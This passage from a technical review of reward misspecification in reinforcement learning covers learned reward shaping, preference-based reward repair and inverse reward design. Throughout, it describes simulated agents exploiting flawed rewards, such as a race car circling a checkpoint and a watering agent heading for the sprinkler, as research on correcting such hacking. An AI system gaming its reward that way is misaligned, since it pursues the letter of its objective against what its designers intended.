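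3. In the outer loop, the algorithm estimates how a small change in each weight would alter the trained policy, and how that would alter the main return. It then moves the weights in the direction that raises the main return.
4. In the inner loop, the policy makes 15 updates on stored episodes using the new mixture, starting from where it left off. The algorithm then returns to step 2.

The third step is the difficult one. Write $\Delta(\theta,\phi)$ for the average update to the policy, which is zero once training has converged. After a small change in the weights, the policy must move to a point where the update is zero again, so

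$$\frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial\phi} + \frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial\theta}\,\frac{d\theta}{d\phi} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{dJ_{\text{main}}}{d\phi} = -\frac{dJ_{\text{main}}}{d\theta}\left(\frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial\theta}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial\phi}$$

Suppose the policy is one number, a driving speed $\theta$. The main return is $-(\theta-1)^2$, which is highest at a speed of 1, and the hint adds $-w(\theta-3)^2$, which is highest at a speed of 3. With $w=1$, the agent settles at a speed of 2. The formula gives $d\theta/dw = 0.5$ there, and the main return falls by 2 per unit of speed. Raising $w$ therefore reduces the main return at a rate of $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, so the outer loop lowers $w$.

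For a neural network, the formula requires inverting a matrix with one row per parameter. BARFI approximates the inverse with a short series, which keeps the amount of computation proportional to the number of parameters.

The slope that the outer loop follows is often zero. Let $w$ be the size of the checkpoint bonus on the race track. The optimal car finishes and earns 8.2 when $w$ is below about 0.42, and it circles and earns 0 when $w$ is above that. Near $w=1$, the slope is zero because the car still circles and earns 0 if the bonus is slightly smaller. Gupta and colleagues deal with this by penalising large policy parameters in the inner loop, which makes the trained policy change gradually as the weights change.

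At the threshold, the two routes tie, so the main return could be 8.2 or 0 depending on which one the agent chooses. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that, in general, the two-level problem is well defined only if the inner problem has a single best policy or all its best policies earn the same main return.

Many mixtures may lead to the same main return, including the one that ignores the hint. To choose among them, BARFI also learns the discount factor used in the inner loop and subtracts a penalty for high discount factors. A mixture can train a good policy at a low discount factor only if it rewards good actions almost immediately, which is what makes a hint useful.

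### Good and misleading hints

Gupta and colleagues tested BARFI with hints of different quality. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the good hint gives a reward of 5 when the agent acts as a well-tuned controller would and −1 otherwise. The misleading hint reverses the signs. In MountainCar, a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and the main reward is 1 for reaching the top. The good hint rewards pushing in the direction of motion, and the weaker hint rewards speed.

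| Training reward | CartPole, good hint | CartPole, misleading hint | MountainCar, good hint | MountainCar, speed hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI's mixture | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Plain sum | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Hint used as a potential | 9.0 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

These scores use the main reward, so the misleading-hint column directly measures whether BARFI prevented misspecification. It did, but it also lowered the score by about 12 points when the hint was good.

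The bottom row is a poor test of the 1999 theorem because three of its four hints depend on the action, which the theorem does not allow. The telescoping sum explains the strange CartPole results. The learner credits each action with the rewards from that step onwards, and the hints among them add up to $-\Phi(s,a)$. The good hint therefore adds $-5$ to the credit for the controller's action and $+1$ to the credit for the other action. The misleading hint creates the opposite incentive, so the agent learns to balance the pole. Gupta and colleagues attribute the results to a smaller effect, the reward of $0.99\times 5-5=-0.05$ for following the controller twice in a row.

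The speed hint depends only on the state, so the theorem covers it, and climbing the hill was still the best policy under the shaped reward. But the agent scored 0.00, which fits the result about the average update, because on average the hint did not push the learner towards that policy.

A grid-world experiment reproduced the race-track problem. The agent receives a reward of 100 for reaching the goal in one corner and a hint reward of 50 for each visit to the centre. At a discount factor of 0.99, stepping into the centre every second move gives a discounted return of about 2,500. An agent trained on the plain sum of the two rewards kept circling the centre, while BARFI learned to penalise the centre and reached the goal.

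In another grid, the hint led the agent back towards the start in one region and towards the goal in a second region. BARFI cancelled the hint in the first region and kept it in the second. A single weight for the whole grid could not have done both.

The method also worked on a harder control task, HalfCheetah, in which a simulated animal runs forward and is penalized for effort. At the usual penalty, ordinary training worked about as well as BARFI. When the penalty was four times as large, only BARFI and a more computationally demanding variant of it made progress.

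These experiments don't test the difficult case in which a misleading hint keeps the agent away from a distant goal. Every episode would then earn zero main reward, and the outer loop could not improve the weights, because it needs some episodes to earn more than others. CartPole avoids this problem by giving a reward for every step the pole stays up. Reward is rare in MountainCar, but even the weaker hint there was partly helpful. BARFI also has ten settings in the grid world that the ordinary algorithm lacks, so the work a designer saves on the hint may go into tuning.

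The mixture is also fitted to a particular learner. Gupta and colleagues prove that a suitable mixture can compensate for known biases in common policy-gradient algorithms. This helps that learner, but the learned reward can't safely be reused with another algorithm as a description of the task. Since the outer loop optimises the main reward, any loophole in that reward becomes a target for both loops.

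### A weight for each action

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, had already posed the two-level problem in a simpler form. They leave the main reward as it is and learn only a weight for the hint, which can differ for every state and action:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r_{\text{main}}(s,a) + z_\phi(s,a)\,r_{\text{hint}}(s,a)$$

They prove that the slope of the main return with respect to the weights is

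$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb E\big[\nabla_\phi \log\pi(s,a)\; Q(s,a)\big]$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected main return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. To raise the main return, the outer loop should change the weights so that training makes actions with a high $Q$ more likely. But nobody can compute directly how the policy depends on the weights, so Hu and colleagues propose three approximations. One feeds the weights to the policy as an extra input, which makes the dependence explicit. Another calculates how the weights affected the most recent policy update and ignores earlier ones. The last carries the effects of earlier updates forward as well, at a higher computing cost.

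Gupta and colleagues object that one or a few updates may not show where training on a mixture will end up, so they work from the end point. But their calculation assumes that the inner loop has converged, and 15 updates may not be enough for that.

Hu and colleagues tested their methods on simulated robots and on a version of CartPole with a single penalty of −1 when the pole falls. They report that the methods used good hints, ignored harmful ones and in some cases turned harmful hints into helpful ones, which is possible because the weights can be negative.

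### Proofs and track records

Bahrpeyma sorts methods whose hints change during training according to the strongest result proved about each. The table covers 21 methods that add a hint to a main reward. One appears twice because it has different guarantees in different settings.

| Strongest result | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy unchanged | 6 | The agent's own value estimates serve as the potential |
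| Best policy recovered in the limit | 1 | Prior beliefs about rewards fade as experience accumulates |
| Another formal result | 4 | The policy eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best |
| No such proof, but main-reward performance guides the hints | 5 | Gupta and colleagues; Hu and colleagues |
| Neither | 6 | Bonuses for reaching unfamiliar states |

The novelty bonus that stranded Whidden's Pokémon agent beside the animated water belongs in the last row. Forbes and colleagues (2025) correct such bonuses at every step, using the agent's value estimates, so that an action that is worse under the main reward never looks better overall. Their proof of this assumes that training settles on a stable policy. In Montezuma's Revenge, their correction kept the benefit of exploring, while earlier corrections did no better than training without a bonus.

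A hint in the top row has the right form, but a training system can still apply it incorrectly. Many deep learning agents store old experience and train on it again. If the program updates the potential for the arrival state in a stored step but keeps the old potential for the departure state, the potential terms no longer cancel.

In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn any advice into a changing potential and claimed to prove that it preserved the best policy. Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the proof was wrong, that the method could change the best policy, and that repairing it removed much of its benefit. They suggest using advice to guide the agent's choice of actions, without changing the reward, and reducing the advice's influence to zero over time.

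No method in Bahrpeyma's sample both adjusts its hints based on measured performance and provably preserves the best policy. The sample is not systematic, and Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work that learned the parameters of potential functions, so methods outside the sample may do both. In principle, a method could do both by using an outer loop to search only over potential functions. But potential functions do not change a policy-gradient learner's average update, so with such a learner the search could do little more than make training less noisy. BARFI's mixture can redirect the learner because its form is unrestricted, but for the same reason it is not guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

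## Learning a correction to a hand-written reward

Potential-based hints and BARFI both rely on the main reward being correct. When it may be wrong, designers can keep it and learn a correction from people's judgements:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{written}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

The hand-written reward stays fixed, and training adjusts the correction $g$, usually a neural network, until their sum fits the preference comparisons. In principle, $g$ can turn any written reward into the true one, since it can equal the difference between them. The method saves labels only if that difference is simpler to learn than the whole reward.

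On the race track, $g$ only has to change the reward for one transition. A correction of −0.6 lowers the checkpoint bonus from 1 to 0.4 and the value of circling from 19.4 to 7.8, just below the 8.2 for finishing. A labeller who always prefers the finishing drive would push the correction further, because at −0.6 the Bradley-Terry formula gives that preference a probability of only 60%. At −1, which removes the bonus, the probability is 99.97%.

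Suppose the designers do want the car to pass the checkpoint, but only once. The correction should then cancel the reward for every pass after the first. But $g$ depends only on the current transition, which is the same on every pass, so the designers would have to add a record of earlier passes to the state. With that record, $g$ can be 0 on the first pass and −1 on every later one, and the best policy is to drive one lap and then finish, which is worth 8.7.

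### Marked behaviour and explanations

Another way to detect repetition is to let the correction depend on several recent steps. Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, do this in a method called ITERS. The agent trains on

$$r_t = r_{\text{written}}(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\,R_s(\text{the last few steps})$$

where $R_s$ predicts how many times a user has objected to behaviour like this, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. (The paper prints a plus sign but describes the term as a penalty.) If the car is circling, a window of six steps always contains a checkpoint and sometimes contains two, so $R_s$ can tell a second pass from a first. The agent still chooses its actions from the current state alone, so it can't always predict when a penalty will come.

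Each round starts with 10,000 or 20,000 steps of training. The user then sees the ten episodes that score highest on the current reward, where an exploit is most likely to appear, and marks any bad stretch. The user can explain the objection by naming a feature of the state, the actions taken, or a rule such as "more than five orders in a week". A program generates 10,000 variations of the marked stretch, keeping whatever the explanation names and randomising the rest, and $R_s$ trains on all of them.

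Gajcin and colleagues tested ITERS on three tasks with simulated users and three random seeds:

| Task | Error in the written reward | What the simulated user marked | Stretches marked, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | Moving forward costs 1, turning is free | Four turns in a row | 3 |
| Inventory | No delivery cost | More than five orders in a week | 4.34 |
| Highway | No penalty for changing lanes | More than two lane changes in five steps | 123.33 |

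In the grid world, the hand-written reward gives only 1 for reaching the goal, so the original agent only turned on the spot. With the best $\lambda$, ITERS performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward in the grid world and the inventory task. In the highway task, where the true reward barely distinguished the agents, ITERS reduced lane changes to the same level as training on the true reward did.

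The method needs few labels largely because users also give explanations. The inventory user supplies the rule missing from the written reward, and someone who can state that rule could add it to the reward directly, as Osei did with the penalty for hiding dirt. The results also depend on $\lambda$. On the highway, values of 0.5 and 1 were too weak to reduce lane changes within 50 rounds, while in the grid world 0.2 worked more slowly than 0.1, probably because the stronger penalty also discouraged good actions. The researchers set $\lambda$ by hand and did not run a study with real users.

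### Residual Reward Models

Preference comparisons ask less of the user than explanations do. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, use them to correct rewards for robots:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'\big(s,a,r^0(s,a)\big)$$

They call $r^0$ the prior reward and $r'$ the residual. The residual also takes the prior's value as an input, which makes it easy to learn a correction such as "subtract more where the prior is high". They justify adding the two by assuming that the true reward is normally distributed around the prior. Under this assumption, the best residual minimises the usual cross-entropy loss plus a multiple of its own square, so it stays small unless a larger correction fits the comparisons better. In practice, they drop the squared term and pass the residual through a tanh function, which limits it to values between −1 and 1.

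The prior can come from three sources:

- **A person.** For the robot arm, the written reward is minus the distance from hand to object and minus the distance from object to goal. For walking robots, it only penalises leaning.
- **A language model.** GPT-5 receives a description of the task and the environment's code and writes a reward function. The researchers keep the best of five attempts and don't revise it.
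- **Demonstrations.** An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm fits a reward to at least 50 demonstrations, which come from an agent trained on the true reward.

Training alternates between the agent and the residual, while the prior stays fixed. In the robot-arm tasks, after every 5,000 steps, a labeller compares 50 pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour. The residual trains on all the comparisons so far, and the program then recalculates the reward of every stored step so that old experience remains usable.

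Cao and colleagues tested the method on four robot-arm tasks, two walking tasks, and two arm tasks with camera images as input, and ran each task with ten random seeds. A program labelled the clips using the true reward. With all three kinds of prior, the method learned faster than PEBBLE, a widely used algorithm that learns the whole reward from comparisons.

Some of the priors were misspecified, so these results measure how well the residual corrects a reward as well as how much it speeds up learning. For example, a reward for moving the hand towards the object gives the agent no reason to do anything with the object. On two of the arm tasks, agents trained only on a prior succeeded at most 60% of the time, while agents with the residual reached 100%. When agents learned from camera images, training on either the hand-written prior or the language-model prior alone gave success rates near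 zero, and adding the residual solved both tasks.

The walking reward from GPT-5 had a milder flaw. It adds up points for speed, posture and height, so a robot that stands still collects half the maximum, compared with a sixth under the true reward. Walking upright at the target speed is optimal under both, so the reward isn't misspecified by the definition used here, but agents can easily get stuck standing still during training. Agents trained with this prior improved more slowly than those trained with the simple penalty for leaning.

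### Keeping the prior fixed

Designers could instead train one network on demonstrations and then on preferences. On a button-pressing task, this fine-tuning stalled at 20% success, while the residual version, built on the same demonstration reward, reached 100%. Cao and colleagues attribute the stall to the change of loss function. When they switched from the demonstration loss to the preference loss after 400,000 steps, the gradient fell almost to zero and the network stopped changing. The residual network uses a single loss throughout. They measured the gradient on only one task, so the stall may not be typical of fine-tuning.

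A fixed prior also limits the damage from bad labels. The table shows success rates on the button task when the labeller gave the wrong answer to a random share of the comparisons:

| Reward | 10% wrong | 15% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Learned entirely from comparisons | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Residual on the written prior | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| Residual on the language-model prior | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| Residual on the demonstration prior | 46.5% | 28.8% |

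Human labellers in the Atari experiments mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs, so the middle column is more realistic. The drop at 15% suggests there is little margin for a higher error rate.

The researchers also trained policies in simulation and ran them on a real robot arm. After 800,000 steps, the residual method pushed a cube to its goal in 95% of trials and PEBBLE in 90%. On a harder task, in which the arm had to pick the cube up and carry it, the residual method succeeded in 95% of trials and PEBBLE in none. The prior was only the distance from hand to cube. The paper reports 100 trials for each rate, but several rates, such as 33.3%, are impossible with 100 trials and would be possible with 60.

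The comparisons for the real arm still came from a program. In a small study with people, five volunteers answered 400 comparisons on a window-opening task, and the residual method again learned faster than PEBBLE. The screen showed each clip's score under the true reward, which a designer who needs human labels would not have. In some pairs, most volunteers still preferred the clip with the lower score because the other looked clumsy.

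### Errors too large for the residual

Because the residual is bounded, the method can't fix every prior. On the race track, a residual of −1 at the checkpoint cancels a bonus of 1. If the bonus were 5, a residual of −1 on all five steps of each lap could still make circling unattractive, but a bonus of 20 would be too large to offset.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and divide the prior by its standard deviation whenever that exceeds 1. (The paper's main text describes a different rule, which also subtracts the mean.) If a car circles and earns 20 on every fifth step, the standard deviation is 8, so the bonus shrinks to 2.5. The residual can cancel this because it can remove up to 1 on each of the five steps. Rescaling works less well when an exploit earns reward at nearly every step, because a nearly constant reward has a small standard deviation. If an agent earns 100 on 99%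 of its steps and nothing on the rest, the standard deviation is about 10. The exploit still earns about 10 per step after rescaling, and the residual can remove only 1 of that.

None of the experiments covers such a case. The priors were already on roughly the same scale as the residual, and the researchers say rescaling left every result unchanged. Even their harshest test, which reversed the sign of the written reward, stayed within the residual's range. With the reversed prior, the agent reached 100% success on the button task but learned a door-unlocking task more slowly than PEBBLE.

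*CoRe* (2026) limits its residual with a tanh but also revises the written part of the reward during training. In each of five searches, a language model proposes four candidate rewards, and the system selects the one that best matches the collected preferences. Rewriting could remove an error that is too large for the residual to correct.

### Comparing the agent with a reference policy

Cao and colleagues' labellers compare clips of the agent with other clips of the same agent. If the agent has settled into an exploit, every clip may show it, and the comparisons then contain little evidence that it is bad. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare the agent with a reference policy instead. Their algorithm, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), repeats these steps:

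1. Train a policy on the current reward, which in the first round is just the written reward.
2. Record $k$ trajectories from this policy and $k$ from the reference policy.
3. Ask for a preference on every pair with one trajectory from each, which gives $k^2$ comparisons.
4. Fit the correction $g$ again from scratch on all the comparisons collected so far.

On the race track, the first policy drives in circles forever. If the reference driver sometimes finishes the race, the labeller can prefer a finished drive to the circling one, so the first round of preferences already reveals the circling.

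The fit still has to choose between two repairs. Lowering the checkpoint bonus by 0.6 makes finishing the better drive, and so does raising the reward at the finish line by 14. The loss function is designed to favour the first repair:

$$L(g) = L_{\text{pref}}(r_{\text{written}}+g) + \frac{\lambda_1}{|\mathcal D^+|}\sum_{\mathcal D^+}\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \frac{\lambda_2}{|\mathcal D^-|}\sum_{\mathcal D^-} g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2$$

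Here $g(\tau)$ is the total discounted correction along a trajectory $\tau$. $\mathcal D^+$ contains the pairs that the hand-written reward ranks the same way the labeller did, and $\mathcal D^-$ contains the rest.

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which makes the corrected reward fit the preferences. The second penalises any change to the rewards of trajectories that the written reward already ranks correctly. If a labeller prefers a drive that finishes quickly to one that finishes slowly, the written reward gives the same ranking, so there is no reason to change the reward of either drive.

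The third term applies to the pairs that the written reward ranks incorrectly, and penalises only changes to the better trajectory's reward. Raising the finish-line reward by 14 adds about 11.45 to the finishing drive's total after discounting, which gives a penalty of $11.45^2 \approx 131$ times $\lambda_2$. This term does not penalise lowering the checkpoint reward. Since the penalties apply to the total change over a trajectory, a positive and a negative change within the same drive can cancel and incur no penalty.

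Lowering the reward is the safer correction when the hand-written reward errs mainly by being too high. Training leads the agent to behaviour that the written reward overrates, so the next comparisons will include it, but behaviour that the reward underrates may never appear in them. To allow for written rewards with both kinds of error, the researchers let $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink as correctly ranked pairs accumulate.

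A small example, adapted from theirs, shows when this works. The agent chooses one of four options, and the reference policy always chooses C.

| Option | Written reward | True reward, case 1 | True reward, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The agent first picks A, and the labeller prefers C. The repair lowers A below C and leaves the others alone, so the agent moves to B. In case 1, B is the best option, so one comparison is enough. With $n$ options, comparing random pairs would take $n/2$ comparisons on average to reach one that involved A. In case 2, the labeller prefers B to C, as the written reward already implies, so the reward doesn't change again. The agent stays with B and never tries D.

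### What the proofs cover

To rule out failures like case 2, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues define a version of PBRR that explores when necessary. It keeps a list of the policies that could still be optimal given the labels so far, and finds the two whose behaviour differs most in ways the labels have not yet tested. The algorithm makes the usual comparison, between the agent and the reference policy, if that would be almost as informative as comparing these two. Otherwise it compares the two. A setting $C_1$ determines how much less informative the usual comparison may be.

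They prove that the total regret of this version over $T$ rounds grows no faster than $\sqrt T$, apart from logarithmic factors. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and halving it takes about four times as many rounds. They assume that a trajectory's true return is a weighted sum of known features and that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. Up to a constant factor of $C_1$, the bound matches one that Pacchiano and colleagues proved in 2023 for learning a reward from scratch, so it gives no theoretical reason to expect that starting from a written reward reduces the number of labels needed.

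The main experiments use a version without the extra exploration, because the list of possibly optimal policies is intractable to compute for large problems. The bound does not cover this version, and in general it could not, because the theorem averages regret over both policies that run in each round. If one of them is always the reference policy, and that policy is not optimal, the average regret per round is at least half of the reference policy's regret.

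The researchers tested the exploring version on three random environments with six states each, for 50,000 rounds. Regret grew more slowly than $\sqrt T$. But with the theorem's uncertainty margin, the algorithm would not have eliminated any policies, so they used a much smaller margin. The test therefore supports the predicted growth rate but does not verify the guarantee.

A second theorem applies to the version without exploration. Suppose a round of training produces the same policy as the round before. Then that policy earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. The proof has three steps:

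1. The labeller has already compared all of this policy's trajectories with all of the reference policy's, because the same policy ran in the previous round.
2. The policy is optimal under the repaired reward, so that reward ranks none of its trajectories below any of the reference policy's.
3. The repaired reward reproduces every label, so the labeller did not consider any of them worse either.

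The theorem assumes error-free labels that reflect each trajectory's regret, which is how much expected true reward its actions gave up compared with the best ones. The experiments instead used noisy labels based on total reward. The theorem also doesn't show that the policy will stop changing, and its guarantee is only as strong as the reference policy. In case 2 above, the agent meets the guarantee by choosing B.

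### Results on four reward-hacking tasks

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on the pandemic, glucose and traffic simulations from Pan and colleagues' benchmark and on a harder layout of the tomato-watering grid. In the glucose simulation, the hand-written reward was based on treatment cost and the true reward on health. A program generated all the preference labels from the true reward, with Bradley-Terry noise.

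| Task | Reference policy | Comparisons per round | Significantly better than every baseline in at least one round? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Imitates real government responses | 6,241 | Yes |
| Glucose | Imitates a few runs of an insulin controller | 1,521 | Yes |
| Traffic | Imitates a few simulated human drives | 361 | No |
| Tomatoes | Learned to water only some of the tomatoes | 361 | Yes |

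One of the five baselines trained on the hand-written reward with a penalty for diverging from the reference policy, using whichever of Laidlaw and colleagues' divergences gave the best results on the true reward. Two others learned the whole reward from comparisons, one with such a penalty and one without. The last two used Cao and colleagues' residual method, again with and without the penalty.

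After two repairs, PBRR outperformed every baseline on three tasks and tied with one on the traffic task. By the end, it matched or beat every baseline and beat the reference policy on all four tasks. The scores are computed with the true reward, so they directly measure a reduction in misspecification.

The original results came from three seeds. The researchers later added six and compared the average of the middle five of the nine, with 95% confidence intervals. PBRR did not significantly outperform every baseline in traffic, but after PBRR received its first labels, no baseline significantly outperformed it on any task. Requiring a significant advantage in at least one round is a lenient test, because a method tested after every round has several chances to pass. Except on the tomato grid, the extra seeds also ran for fewer rounds than the original three.

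The method is meant to reduce labeling but still needs many labels. In the pandemic simulation, two rounds require about 12,500 comparisons of complete simulated epidemics. Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 comparisons per Atari game, but each covered a second or two of play. An expert could reduce the work by ranking the 79 trajectories from each policy instead of judging every pair, though the experiments don't test this.

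The researchers say that PBRR never uses privileged information. But they chose the learning rates and network sizes for the correction using comparisons that included a policy trained on the true reward, which a designer would not have. They did the same for the methods that learn a reward from scratch, so this should not favour PBRR over those methods, but all the results may be better than a designer would get in practice.

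### Which parts matter

Replacing the three-term loss with the ordinary preference loss made PBRR less stable and lowered its final score on every task. On the tomato grid, the ordinary loss raised the reward for whatever the reference policy did, so the agent learned to water only the same three tomatoes as that policy. Dropping just one of the two penalties hurt performance only in the pandemic and glucose simulations.

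Even with the three-term loss added, the residual baselines performed worse than PBRR except in traffic, so the comparisons with the reference policy also contribute to PBRR's performance. Replacing half of these comparisons with pairs from the agent's own behaviour worsened early results on the tomato and pandemic tasks but improved the final result on the pandemic task.

PBRR does not need a good reference policy, because it uses the policy only to show labellers different behaviour. It did about as well when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network. This is a practical advantage over the divergence penalties, which need a reasonably good reference policy. However, the guarantee of matching the reference policy is worth very little when that policy is random.

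Learning the whole reward from comparisons failed on the tomato grid much as in the checkpoint example. After 1,800 comparisons, the learned reward gave credit every time the agent entered a cell with a tomato, while the true reward gives credit only for the first visit. The agent found one tomato and stayed there. Trajectories that visited more tomatoes were always preferred, so the comparisons did not distinguish first visits from repeated ones. PBRR did not make this error, presumably because the hand-written reward already credited only first visits.

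### Why the residual method failed on these tasks

The residual design that worked on robot arms did poorly on the hacking tasks. In the tomato grid, the first policy goes straight to the sprinkler, where every tomato appears watered. So all the comparisons are between trips to the sprinkler, and the labeller prefers trips that happen to pass more tomatoes. The correction raises the reward for those tomatoes, which makes the same route more attractive. The agent never visits the upper half of the grid, so further labels only refine the reward along the route it already takes.

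In the robot-arm tasks, the written reward trains the agent to move the hand towards the object, so the agent's own clips include both better and worse attempts at the real task, which the labeller needs to see. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that this explains the difference.

The reversed prior is hard to reconcile with that explanation, since it pushed the arm away from the object and the method still recovered. Timing may explain the difference in results. Cao and colleagues collect the first labels after a few thousand steps, when the agent is still trying many behaviors, while the hacking experiments train a full policy on the written reward before collecting any labels. The hacking experiments also compare whole episodes or very long segments instead of 50-step clips, which makes it harder to find the step at fault. They also keep the tanh limit on the residual, which PBRR's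 correction does not have. No experiment has tested these differences separately.

### When repair fails

Stronger optimisation can expose errors that remain after a reward is repaired. The researchers froze the repaired rewards and trained new policies on them. With the original amount of training, the new policies were close to optimal in the pandemic, glucose and traffic simulations. With more training, performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulations but eventually deteriorated in the glucose simulation. The researchers recommend training new policies for no longer than the policies were trained during repair. To save computing time, they had already made those runs shorter than the ones in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments.

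PBRR also depends on reasonably accurate labels. On the tomato grid, it performed worse when the researchers doubled the noise parameter, which would, for example, lower the labeller's chance of judging a comparison correctly from 90% to 75%. These errors are random, and none of the experiments includes labellers who systematically misjudge what they see.

The researchers also tested hand-written rewards that were too low instead of too high. A version of the tomato reward that penalised three of the nine tomatoes took more comparisons to correct, but the agent still came close to the optimum. In the traffic task, they removed the reward for speed, and one round of labels was enough. In the pandemic task, they reduced the penalty for critical cases to a twentieth, which by their own definition makes the reward too high, so it doesn't test the same weakness.

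When the written reward was a randomly initialised network with no information about the task, PBRR fell well short of the optimum on the tomato grid. The researchers recommend learning the reward from scratch in such cases. A designer therefore needs some idea of how far to trust the written reward before deciding to repair it.

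## Treating a written reward as evidence

Repairing a reward requires a labeller who has seen the bad behaviour. When a robot meets something new after training, no labeller has judged it, and the written reward may give it an arbitrary value. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the environment the designer had in mind. For example, if the designer wrote the reward for a map with grass and roads but no lava, the robot can use it to infer how the designer values grass and roads, but can infer little about lava.

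### Inferring the true reward

The central assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. Suppose every reward is a weighted sum of features. Let $\hat w$ be the weights the designer wrote and $w$ a candidate for the true weights. Let $\bar\phi_v$ be the average feature totals of a robot that plans with weights $v$ in the training environment. If $w$ is the true reward, the written reward earns a true return of $w\cdot\bar\phi_{\hat w}$ there, and the probability that the designer writes it is

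$$P(\hat w\mid w)=\frac{e^{\beta\, w\cdot\bar\phi_{\hat w}}}{Z(w)},\qquad Z(w)=\int e^{\beta\, w\cdot\bar\phi_v}\,dv$$

The number $\beta$ describes the designer's skill. At zero the designer writes rewards at random, and at high values the designer almost always writes one of the best. Bayes' rule then turns a prior over true rewards into a posterior:

$$P(w\mid\hat w)\;\propto\;P(\hat w\mid w)\,P(w)$$

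$Z(w)$ is hard to compute because it includes a term for every reward the designer could have written, and each term requires solving a planning problem to find out what the robot would do. We can't drop $Z(w)$, because its value depends on $w$.

### A map without lava

Suppose each step gives a reward of −1. On the training map, the robot can reach its target in 8 steps by road or in 4 steps by a short cut that crosses two cells of grass. The designer, who has not thought about lava, writes a reward that subtracts an extra 5 for each cell of grass and nothing extra for lava. The robot starts with four equally likely candidates for the true reward and assumes the designer chose from the same four. Let $\beta$ be 1.

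| Cost of grass | Cost of lava | Probability that the designer writes this reward | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 49.9% | 49.1% |
| 5 | 10 | 49.9% | 49.1% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 0 | 10 | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The written reward sends the robot along the road, which is worth −8 under all four candidates, so the numerators are equal and only $Z(w)$ distinguishes the rows. If grass has no penalty, the shortcut is worth −4, and a competent designer would probably have written a reward that led to it. The robot therefore assigns a 98% probability to grass having a penalty of 5. The posterior for lava is the same as the prior because no route on the training map crosses lava.

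The robot then faces a new map, where it can take 4 steps across one cell of lava or 10 steps of road. If it follows the written reward literally, it crosses the lava, because −4 is better than −10. It also crosses if it plans with the posterior average, under which lava costs 5 and the short route is worth −9. It takes the road only if it plans with the worst-case candidate reward, under which the short route is worth −14.

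Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two ways to approximate $Z(w)$. The first samples a limited number of alternative rewards and plans for each. The second sums over possible trajectories instead of possible rewards. This amounts to pretending that the designer demonstrated the behaviour that the written reward produces $\beta$ times, and then applying inverse reinforcement learning.

### Planning for the worst candidate

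In the experiments, the robot samples candidate rewards from the posterior and picks the trajectory with the best worst-case reward. It can use one worst candidate for the whole trajectory or choose the worst candidate separately at each step. The second version is more cautious and worked much better. If a route crosses two unfamiliar kinds of terrain, the first version can penalise both only if a single sampled candidate does, while the second can use a different candidate for each.

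Worst-case planning also needs a baseline. Suppose one candidate reward gives action A a score of 5 and action B a score of 2, and another gives them 1 and 2. B has the better worst case, 2 against 1. If we add 10 to both of the second candidate's scores, B still scores higher than A under that candidate, but A now has the better worst case, 5 against 2. The researchers therefore measure each candidate's reward relative to a baseline. The best baseline they found was the return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training.

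### Lavaland

The experiments use a grid called Lavaland. The training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also contain 5% lava. The outcome measure is the share of runs in which the robot enters lava.

In one version, the robot has a feature for each kind of terrain, including lava. In another, two sensors identify the terrain and always agree during training, but on the test maps lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A reward based on either sensor would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the robot cannot tell which sensor the designer meant to use. The cautious planner heads for a target that both sensors recognise. In both versions, the robot with the cautious planner entered lava less often than one that followed the written reward literally.

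The harder versions have no lava feature. Instead, the robot observes 50 numbers for each cell, and their distribution depends on the terrain. When the designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of the safe terrains, the results were about as good as in the simple versions. When the designer trained a terrain classifier and based the reward on its output, every method did much worse, partly because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target.

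These results measure whether the robot entered lava, but not how much useful work it did, and a robot that never moved would also avoid lava. The researchers chose their planner by comparing variants on the two simple versions, so the results there may somewhat overstate how well the method works. They acknowledge that a robot that avoids lava because it is unexpected would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold.

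### One reward per environment

A single written reward has to work in every training environment at once, and fixing it for one environment can break it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each and treat all of them as evidence about one true reward:

$$P(w\mid\hat w_1,\dots,\hat w_N)\;\propto\;P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(\hat w_i\mid w, M_i)$$

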